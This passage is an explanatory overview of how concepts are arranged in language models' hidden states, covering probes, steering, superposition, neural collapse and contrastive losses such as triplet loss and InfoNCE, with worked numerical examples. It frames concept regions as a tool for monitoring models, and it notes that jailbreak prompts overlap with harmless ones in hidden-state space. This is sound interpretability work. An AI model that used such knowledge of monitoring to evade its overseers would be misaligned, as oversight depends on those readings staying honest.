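# Organising a language model's hidden states by concept: gathering like examples and separating unlike ones

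## What does it mean for a concept to occupy a region of a model's hidden states?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Some training methods rearrange hidden states by subject, so that those for texts about violence lie close together and those for texts about honesty lie elsewhere. The literature often calls this disentanglement, and its usual purpose is monitoring. If each subject has its own region, an observer can tell what a text or an answer is about from where its hidden state lies.

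"Place" and "close" have their geometric meanings here. A list of two numbers is a point on a flat map, and a list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formulas for distances and angles are the same as on the map.

### Tokens, layers and positions

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and multiplying the vector at the last layer by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token that could come next.

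A hidden state is this vector at one position after one layer. Papers also call it an activation or a representation. *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), lays out the final hidden states of a text as a table with one row per token position and one column for each number in the vector. Every layer has such a table, so a text of 200 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, produces 6,400 hidden states, each several thousand numbers long. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these raw numbers are opaque to a human reader.

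### One vector per text

To locate a whole text, researchers have to reduce thousands of vectors to one. Most of the work described here chooses one layer and takes the vector at the last token. It uses the last token because attention, the mechanism through which one position draws on others, runs only backwards in these models, so only the last position can draw on the entire text.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, had another reason to choose the last token of the prompt. The model computes the first word of its answer from that position, so they could compare the information in the hidden state there with the model's answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, a paper on a training method that separates concepts, read the last token of the combined question and answer, usually a special marker that ends the turn.

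A text's hidden states can be read at the last token or across several tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the last token's vector with the average over all the tokens the model generated. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token reading with max pooling, which uses the strongest response at any token. Reading the last token separated their labelled texts better for both concepts tested, truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models.

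Researchers also choose which layer to read. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker read layer 14 and Chen and colleagues read layer 25, both counting from zero. A concept's region is therefore always specific to a layer and a token position. A story that turns violent in the middle and ends with an apology still gives one point, and its location depends on how much information from the middle reaches the last token.

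### Three meanings of "concept"

Methods that gather concepts into regions treat a concept as a labelled set of examples. For Chen and colleagues, "algebra" is the set of algebra problems in a mathematics dataset, and "violence" is the set of question-and-answer pairs with that label in a safety dataset. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that a concept is a relation between a symbol and a set of concrete examples. Someone who has the concept "red" can go from the word to red things and from a red thing to the word.

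The definition is easy to work with, but the sets it produces also reflect any accidental differences between the labelled examples. If the violent examples happen to be longer than the honest ones, the set called "violence" is also a set of long texts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) add in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that human-labelled datasets exclude any concept that is not obvious to the people who made them.

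A second group of researchers identifies a concept with a direction in the space of hidden states. They treat a hidden state as a sum of simpler vectors, each standing for something specific, and a concept is present to the degree that the hidden state extends along its vector. One hidden state can then hold many concepts at once, some strongly and some faintly. If concepts are regions instead, a hidden state cannot lie in two that training has pushed apart. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their safety data by keeping only harmful examples with a single type of risk, which excluded any text that was both violent and discriminatory.

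In the third meaning, a concept is a hidden variable, such as tense, sentiment or topic, whose value helps to generate the words. Labels are then only evidence about the variable. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts this way, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) models them in much the same way.

Liu and colleagues also connect this meaning to directions. They prove that, if a text leaves almost no doubt about the values of its concepts and two further conditions hold, the vector from which a model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted mixture of the logarithms of the probabilities of each concept's possible values, given the text. Two texts on the same topic that differ in tense and sentiment would share the topic part of this mixture and differ in the tense and sentiment parts. The theorem does not imply that hidden states for the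 same topic lie close together, so something else would have to produce such regions.

### Mean, spread, distance and angle

The mean of a labelled set is the average of its hidden states, computed separately for each coordinate. The set's spread is how far the states scatter around that mean. The scatter can be wide in one direction and narrow in another, so a full description of the spread needs a table of variances and covariances (a covariance matrix). The simplest measure of the distance between two concepts is the straight-line distance between their means.

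Raw distances between hidden states are not comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average per-dimension variance within a concept was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, an open model from Google. A gap between concept means that would be large in Llama is negligible in Gemma, so gaps are meaningful only relative to the spread within each concept.

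Cosine similarity, the fourth quantity, compares directions and ignores length. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when both vectors point the same way from the origin, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Aggregation means making the hidden states of one concept more alike, and separation means making those of different concepts less alike. Disentanglement in the strict sense also requires that one concept can be read or changed without disturbing the others, though many papers use the word for separation alone. Two concepts are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide all the hidden states of one from all those of the other. A concept is compact if its spread is small compared with its distance from neighbouring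 concepts.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

Nearest-mean reading assigns a hidden state to the concept whose mean it most resembles, and it requires only those means. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) call this method Self-Sim in *Beyond External Monitors*, their paper on TELLME, a later version of SEER.

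Steering pushes a model's output towards a concept by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model is running. A common choice of direction is the difference between the mean hidden state of examples with the concept and the mean of those without it.

Concept erasure changes hidden states so that a probe can no longer predict the concept from them. In the simple form that Ding and Zhang use, it subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along one or a few directions.

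### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Concept A has two examples, at (1, 4) and (1, −4), and concept B has two, at (3, 4) and (3, −4). The mean of A is (1, 0) and the mean of B is (3, 0).

A linear probe that gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, with a threshold of 2, sorts all four points correctly. Nearest-mean reading by cosine similarity fails completely, because (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction from the origin.

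| Hidden state | Concept | Cosine with A's mean | Cosine with B's mean | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| (1, −4) | A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| (3, 4) | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| (3, −4) | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.47 | 4.00 |

Each point has the same cosine with A's mean as with B's. Straight-line distance to the means assigns all four points correctly, but by a thin margin. Comparing examples with one another by cosine is worse than comparing them with the means, because (1, 4) has a cosine of −0.88 with the other member of A and 0.92 with B's (3, 4).

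So the two concepts are separable, but they are neither compact nor easy to read. They are not compact because the two examples of A lie 8 apart, while the means lie only 2 apart. Shrinking the vertical spread almost to nothing would make them compact, but each state would still have the same cosine with both means, because the means lie in the same direction from the origin. Subtracting the average of all four points, (2, 0), breaks this tie by moving the means to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each state then has a cosine of 0.24 with its own mean and −0.24 with the other.

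Something similar happens in real models. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, a study of 14 models from three families, reports that a few very large coordinates dominate the raw cosine similarities in Gemma 3. The study subtracted the average hidden state before making comparisons. Without this step, the Gemma results were very noisy, but the other models did not need it.

In the example, the spread happens to run at right angles to the line between the means. If the means stay the same but A's examples are at (5, 4) and (−3, −4) and B's are at (7, 4) and (−1, −4), the spread is slanted. A point's position along the line between the means is its first number, which is 5 and −3 for A and 7 and −1 for B, so A and B overlap. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives 1 for both A examples and 3 for both B examples, which separates them perfectly. That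 probe can't be found from the means alone, because it depends on the direction of the spread.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored held-out texts along a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the texts with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that sets how far the spread counts. A very large λ gives back the plain difference between the means. A smaller one corrects for the slant. Their yardstick was the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so that 0.5 is guessing; in the slanted example, scoring by the first number gets 0.75. Along the plain difference between means the three models reached 0.60 to 0.89 for truthfulness and sentiment. With the best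 correction they reached 0.96 to 0.98. The information was there all along, and the simplest way of reading it missed a good part of it.

However, separability alone is a weak property. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common when each hidden state has several thousand numbers, a flat boundary can split almost any set of points under almost any labelling, including a random one. A probe's score therefore means little unless it holds on examples that were not used to fit the probe. Ding and Zhang also trained a control probe on shuffled labels, and the real probe scored 0.30 to 0.36 higher.

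### Why people want regions

If the hidden states for each concept formed a compact, separate region, people would have less need for separately trained detectors and decoders. Chen and colleagues object in the SEER paper that these tools are themselves hard to understand, so one opaque system ends up explaining another. They hope that if the hidden states of different concepts lie apart, people can "easily know which concept the LLM is considering". The hidden states of texts related to violence, for example, would all fall in one region, well away from those for honesty and bias. An observer could then recognise a dangerous concept from the hidden state's position alone and step in while the model is still working on its answer.

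## How are concepts arranged before any extra training?

A language model arranges its hidden states partly by meaning even without training on labelled concepts. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so the arrangement has to come from the text itself. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) explain this mathematically in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They start from a table, with a row for every word and a column for every context, that records which words followed each context in the training data. Contexts that allow the same next words have similar columns, and training gives them similar vectors.

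Zhao and Thrampoulidis used a toy dataset of sentences that pair an attribute, such as growing roots, with an organism. They broke the table of organisms and attributes into independent patterns and ranked these by how much of the table each accounts for. The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A model also learns strong patterns sooner than weak ones during training, so it would learn to tell plants from animals before mammals from fish.

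The proof assumes that a hidden state has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The theory therefore describes an idealised model, and the arrangement in real models has to be measured.

### Concepts as directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea that a concept is a direction back to 2013. In that year Mikolov and colleagues found regular steps between the word vectors of recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model. The step from "man" to "woman", for example, was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The claim that large language models encode concepts in this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the sum of concept vectors described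 earlier takes the form

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this is right, two texts about violence can lie far apart and still have similar values along the violence direction.

Much evidence supports a modest form of the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal, and steering along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The paper calls the strong form, in which every concept has its own universal and disentangled direction, "almost certainly false".

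Some information needs more than one direction. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts with worked examples of a relation between two things, and the model had to infer the relation and apply it. Accuracy fell when they corrupted the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed on a relation. They then copied part of the hidden state from the run on the original prompt into the run on the corrupted one. Copying a part with 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model's answer depends on that part of the hidden state.

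Researchers also disagree about what the hypothesis claims. The 2026 survey questions whether its usual form is falsifiable, and argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which arrangements they count as the same. For example, stretching the space of hidden states tenfold in one direction preserves a flat boundary between two concepts but changes distances and angles. Someone who counts the stretched arrangement as the same as the original can therefore make claims about linear readability but not about compact regions, since stretching can turn a compact region into a long one.

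### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), following earlier work, defines as representing many sparse features in overlapping parts of the space. A sparse feature is one that is present in only a few texts.

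Three concepts in a plane show how superposition works. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When a text contains only the first concept, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero correctly identifies it. When a text contains all three concepts equally, the vectors add up to zero, every reading is zero, and no concept is detected. Superposition works as long as few concepts occur together. Concepts interfere less in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because a very large number of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another.

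Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks in 2022. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that features in such toy models can form polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and tetrahedra), a more regular structure than a collection of directions.

Superposition makes it harder to estimate the direction for a concept. If violent texts also mention weapons more often than other texts do, the estimated direction for violence will include some of the direction for weapons, even when the model has a separate direction for violence.

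### Topics that a flat boundary can separate

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of linear readability in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They passed scientific abstracts from six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) through 11 open models, using up to 20,000 abstracts per field. At every layer, they took the last token's hidden state for each abstract and looked for a flat boundary between each of the 15 pairs of fields. A pair counted as separable only if the boundary made no errors.

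| Model | Dimensions | Best layer | Average accuracy there | Separable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 38–40 of 40 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4,096 | 32 of 32 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3,584 | 40 of 42 | 99.84% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2,304 | 25 of 26 | 99.70% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 47 of 48 | 98.70% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 12 of 12 | 96.68% | 0 of 15 |

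The models most often failed to perfectly separate computer science from electrical engineering, two fields that share much of their subject matter. Even the smallest model, which separated no pair perfectly, misplaced only about 3% of abstracts on average.

The perfect scores are not a trivial result of having too few examples, because every pair had more than 31,000 abstracts, at least six times the number of dimensions in the largest model. The trend with model size is harder to interpret, because larger models may represent the fields better, but their extra dimensions also make a boundary easier to find.

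Saglam and colleagues then masked rare words to test whether the models relied on jargon. Masking the rarest 10% of words was enough to make the separation between computer science and electrical engineering imperfect, but most other pairs stayed highly separable until the rarest 50 to 60% were masked. So the models don't depend on a few technical terms, although other features of each field's prose may still distinguish it.

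In the final layer of chat models, plainly worded harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters, but jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, overlapped with harmless requests that had a similar story-like framing. The hidden states still contained information about harmfulness that the clusters did not show. A six-layer classifier trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

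### How far apart the regions lie

Two regions can be separable and still lie close together. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured the distance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, an older model from Google that reads a sentence in both directions. They took 100 sentences per class and averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence's tokens. They then divided the average distance between sentences of different classes by the average distance within a class, with distance based on cosine similarity. A ratio of 1 means that sentences from different classes are, on average, no farther apart than sentences from the same class.

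| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Even a definition of an algorithm and a line from *Hamlet* are only about 1.4 times as far apart as two sentences of the same class, so the regions are broad compared with the gaps between them. Ponde and colleagues conclude that related subjects lie closer together than distant ones. This is slightly true in GPT-OSS, but in BERT the related pair was slightly further apart than the distant pair, so the evidence for a smooth progression is weak.

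The hate speech result is much clearer. The two classes have almost the same mean, and Ponde and colleagues checked whether they at least differ in spread. They compared the classes' covariance matrices with

F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖),

where ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that F is 0 when the two spreads are identical. The academic pairs scored between 1.2 and 1.3. Hate speech scored 0.42 in GPT-OSS and 0.49 in BERT. When they shuffled the labels at random, a difference as large as the one in GPT-OSS turned up 2.5% of the time, and one as large as BERT's turned up 13% of the time. Putting an instruction to classify the text before each sentence made the difference smaller.

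The hate speech label may be part of the problem. All the tweets came from one collection about the 2020 American election, and one of those labelled as hate speech only accuses people of worshipping a dictator. If people can't agree on what counts as hate speech, there is little reason to expect a model to separate it from other tweets. The academic pairs were easier to separate because textbook definitions and famous quotations differ in style as well as subject. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the information is missing, since comparing means can overlook it, as happened with Sadeghi and Becker's models. Ponde and colleagues did not fit a probe, and they accept that a classifier might still separate the examples.

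### Whose concepts?

All these studies begin with categories that people chose. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) could compare several kinds of category on the same material. They generated 1,600 puzzles. In each one, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a layout (what is on the grid), a selector (which objects change) and an action (what happens to them), and belongs to one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count".

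Mondorf and colleagues took the hidden state of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, at the end of the last example. For each puzzle, they measured how often another puzzle with the same label lay closer than a puzzle with a different label, where 50% is chance. In the early layers, puzzles grouped mostly by layout. Grouping by action then strengthened and reached 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector.

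When Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike, the peak figure for action fell by less than two percentage points, to 71.6%. Visual features of the grids alone gave about 60%. The model was therefore grouping puzzles by what the solver has to do, not only by how they look. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether the model uses the grouping to solve the puzzles.

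A person who sorted the puzzles into the 16 concepts matched the intended label 96.75% of the time, so the concepts were obvious to a human reader. But the model did not group the puzzles mainly by these concepts, so training that gathers hidden states by human labels may have to work against the model's existing groupings.

For everyday objects, though, the model's arrangement is much closer to the human one. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. They placed between 1 and 120 solved examples before each description. They computed the similarity of every pair of concepts from the hidden states and checked whether the pattern of similarities stayed the same as the examples changed. The pattern from 120 examples correlated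 at 0.800 with the pattern from one example and at 0.970 with the pattern from 24. The share of correct words also rose, from 79.5% to 89.5%.

These similarities also matched human judgements. On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, their correlation with the ratings was 0.776, against 0.464 for FastText, a set of fixed word vectors. In a second test, where people had picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's similarities predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

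Xu and colleagues ran the same analysis on 66 other open models. Those that did well on the task had similar patterns, while those that did badly differed from one another. The positions of concepts relative to one another therefore stay stable across contexts and across models that do well on the task, although a region's exact position can change with the preceding words.

### Which layers separate concepts best

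In all 11 models that Saglam and colleagues tested, the fields were easiest to separate at the last layer or within two layers of it. They suggest this is because a fixed matrix produces the token scores, so any distinction that affects the next word has to be linear by then. Separability does not always rise smoothly towards the end. In the Gemma models, it dips at layers that draw only on nearby tokens, which alternate with layers that draw on the whole text.

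In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states from each layer as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. They attribute this to the last layer being too specialised in predicting the next token.

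Saglam and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate two broad fields, while Skean and colleagues measured how useful the hidden states are for many tasks, some of which depend on distances. The best layer also depends on the kind of concept. Broad topics are clearest near the end. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which shallow layers were enough for simple tasks but complex abstractions needed deeper ones. In the grid puzzles, grouping by action was strongest at layer 39 and slightly weaker, at 70.5%, in the final layer.

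### Why the regions stay broad

Some networks do shrink each class almost to a point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 in image classifiers that had continued training after they stopped making errors, and named it neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

- the final hidden states of each class shrink towards their mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart;
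- the classifier's weights line up with the class means;
- the classifier gives the same answers as nearest-mean reading.

Complete collapse would erase the relations between meanings in a language model's hidden states, although the structure looks ideal for monitoring. The model's classes are the possible next tokens, so every context that leads to "dog" would have the same hidden state, and "dog" would be as far from "cat" as from "seven".

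Ordinary language modelling meets none of the conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of dimensions, but a vocabulary is far larger. Classes should be equally common, but some words are more common than others. Similar inputs should have the same label, but the same opening can have several continuations. In the stories Wu and Papyan used, for instance, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time. Training should continue until the loss is near zero, but language models usually see their data only a few times.

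Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, of 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Larger and longer-trained models moved towards collapse in some respects. Their class means spread out more evenly, and picking the class with the nearest mean matched the model's own prediction more often. The weights did not line up with the class means. Wu and Papyan also report that the spread within classes fell sharply with size, but their measure divides the spread twice by the squared distance between class means. If every hidden state doubled in length, the measure would fall to a quarter although the arrangement had not changed. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same extra division created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work.

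Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance, which do not depend on scale, in 14 ordinary pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study grouped hidden states by the token that follows, then sorted those tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of the models, differences among contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91% of the variance, and differences between categories made up only 4 to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, the exception, the category means were nearly in line with one another and the category share was 28%. These categories are clusters of next tokens, not topics such as violence, but they give an idea of how little of the total variation broad groupings account for.

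Abrahao argues that the spread is no sign of unfinished training, because the model needs it to choose between words. Take a category with two words, "cat" and "dog". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "cat" in a given context when the next word is one of the two, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the information that the context gives about the choice. Then the spread D of the category's hidden states satisfies

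D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²,

where R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two words' output vectors. The reasoning has three steps. If context affects the choice, q must vary from one context to another. A probability of this kind changes by at most a quarter of the change in the score behind it, so the score must vary even more. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the hidden state must vary as well. If half the contexts make "cat" 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely, then q̄ is 0.5, I is about 0.37, and D has to be at least 1.47/R².

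Abrahao proved the result only for categories of two words. It held for all 286 word pairs tested, but only as a loose lower limit, since the variance of the score was typically 21 times the minimum.

It remains unclear how the broad categories develop during training. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small models on an artificial language of two colours and four shapes, in which each combination had its own unrelated label. Early on, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar hidden states. With enough capacity and training time, this similarity faded and the model moved towards keeping all eight labels equally far apart. Abrahao measured the share of variance between categories at saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. This share peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5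 to 7% by the middle of training, but then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Unlike the artificial language, real text continually requires choices that depend on context.

Models trained to sort texts into a few classes don't necessarily collapse either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse in BERT after a normal amount of training on two text classification datasets. Compact concept regions therefore need a training objective that rewards them. Near the output, that objective competes with next-word prediction, because shrinking a region too far removes variation the model uses to choose words.

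## Which training objectives gather one concept and separate it from others?

Researchers train a model by defining a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and adjusting the weights to lower it. To gather a concept, the loss can penalise the distance between hidden states of texts with the same label. If the loss does only this, a model can reach zero by giving every text the same hidden state, which is useless. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) describes the same problem in image models, which could represent every patch of a picture with one constant vector. Contrastive losses prevent this by also penalising similarity between examples that do not belong together.

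These losses work on pairs of texts. Two texts about the same concept form a positive pair, and two about different concepts form a negative pair. The anchor is the text that the others are compared with.

One small example can illustrate most of the losses below. The anchor is a text about violence. Its hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that of another text about violence, 0.6 with that of a text about bias and 0.3 with that of a text about honesty. If every hidden state has length 1, the straight-line distance between two of them is √(2 − 2cos), so the distances are 0.63, 0.89 and 1.18.

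### Pairs and triplets

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun published one of the first contrastive losses in 2006. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write it as

L = (1 − Y) · ½ d² + Y · ½ max(0, m − d),

where d is the distance between the two hidden states, Y is 0 for a positive pair and 1 for a negative pair, and m is a chosen margin. (The 2006 original also squares the second part.) The part with d² gathers. The part with the margin separates, and it drops to zero once a negative pair is at least m apart. With a margin of 1, the two violent texts cost 0.20, violence and bias cost 0.05, and violence and honesty cost nothing.

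Without the margin, training could lower the loss forever by pushing negative pairs further apart. Simko and colleagues report this problem in RepBend, a safety method whose distance terms can decrease towards negative infinity unless its users choose carefully when to stop training.

The gathering part has no such limit, since it reaches zero only when all texts about a concept map to the same point. That collapse would leave a language model unable to choose words. The margin is also an absolute distance, so a value that suits Llama would be meaningless for Gemma, whose hidden states vary on a far larger scale, unless training first rescales the hidden states to a common length.

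The triplet loss compares distances with each other. Schroff and colleagues developed it for face recognition in 2015, and others later used it for text. For an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n,

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Minimising d(a, p) pulls the anchor and the positive together, while minimising −d(a, n) pushes the anchor and the negative apart. The loss is zero once the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is. With a margin of 0.5, the triplet with the bias text has a loss of 0.24 and the one with the honesty text has a loss of zero. A concept's examples can therefore stay spread out, provided that examples of other concepts are far enough away. Simko and colleagues, who use a triplet loss to defend models against jailbreaks, argue that relative distances between hidden states are more meaningful than absolute ones.

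The weakness of triplet loss is that each triplet contains only one negative. After some training, most randomly drawn triplets have zero loss, so they no longer change the model. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, examples that are easy to confuse with the positive, such as the bias text here.

### InfoNCE

InfoNCE compares the anchor with one positive and many negatives at once. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced it as a classification problem: given several candidates, only one of which is the anchor's true partner, pick out the partner. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, with cosine similarity,

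L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the similarity between the anchor and its partner, the sⱼ are its similarities with the negatives, and τ is a number called the temperature. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works as the probability of choosing the true partner. The similarity s₊ gathers, because raising it raises the fraction. The negatives appear only in the denominator, and they separate, because lowering their similarity also raises the fraction.

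With a temperature of 0.1, the three similarities in the example become e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e³ ≈ 20. The probability of the true partner is 2,981 / 3,404, or 0.876, and the loss is 0.133. The table shows the effect of changing one similarity at a time.

| Change | Positive | Bias | Honesty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
| Raise the positive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.051 |
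| Lower the nearer negative | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.013 |
| Lower the farther negative | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.127 |

Lowering the bias text's similarity by 0.3 removes nine-tenths of the loss, while lowering the honesty text's by the same amount removes almost none. The loss changes with each negative's similarity at the rate pⱼ/τ, where pⱼ is the negative's share of the denominator. The bias text's share is 11.9% and the honesty text's is 0.6%, so InfoNCE pushes the bias text away 20 times as hard, without a separate step to select hard negatives. The pull on the positive equals the sum of the two pushes, so it also depends mostly on the nearest negative.

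The temperature decides how strongly the nearest negative dominates.

| Temperature | Loss in the example | Push on the bias text relative to the honesty text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.886 | 1.35 times |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 20 times |
| 0.07 | 0.057 | 73 times |

The temperature also determines how far apart concepts must be before the loss stops pushing them further. Three concepts can all be at most 120 degrees from one another, with cosines of −0.5. At a temperature of 1, even this arrangement leaves a loss of 0.37, so the pressure to separate them never stops. At 0.1, the loss is already below 0.0001 when the concepts are at right angles. A low temperature therefore requires less separation overall but concentrates nearly all of the pressure on the closest concepts. These tend to be the related ones, which may have been close together for good reason before this training.

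*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* also shows what the best possible score would be. Up to a constant factor, exp(s/τ) should equal the probability of a candidate given the anchor, divided by its probability as a random draw. When labels define the pairs, two texts x and x′ in a positive pair have nothing in common by design except their concept, and this ratio becomes

Σ꜀ p(c | x) p(c | x′) / p(c),

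where c runs over the concepts. For three equally common concepts with unmistakable labels, the ratio is 3 for any two texts about the same concept and 0 for any two texts about different ones. Everything else in the texts drops out. An ideal solution would therefore treat two algebra problems as identical whatever their numbers, which suits a sorting machine but not a model that has to solve them.

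### NT-Xent and Barlow Twins

NT-Xent, which Hinton and three co-authors introduced for images in 2020, is InfoNCE with more negatives. Suppose that a training batch, the group of texts behind one adjustment of the weights, contains two texts for each of B concepts. InfoNCE compares the first text of one pair with the second texts of all the others, which gives B − 1 negatives. NT-Xent also compares it with the other pairs' first texts:

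L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s′ⱼ/τ)) ],

where the s′ⱼ are the similarities with those first texts. The numerator gathers and both sums separate. If the two extra negatives in the example also had cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, the loss would rise from 0.133 to 0.250 although no hidden state had moved. Each anchor faces a harder choice, and the batch is more likely to contain a close negative.

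Barlow Twins, which Zbontar and colleagues published in 2021, has no negative pairs. It compares coordinates of the hidden states where the other losses compare texts. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across the pairs in a batch, between coordinate i of the first texts and coordinate j of the second texts. The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + w Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²,

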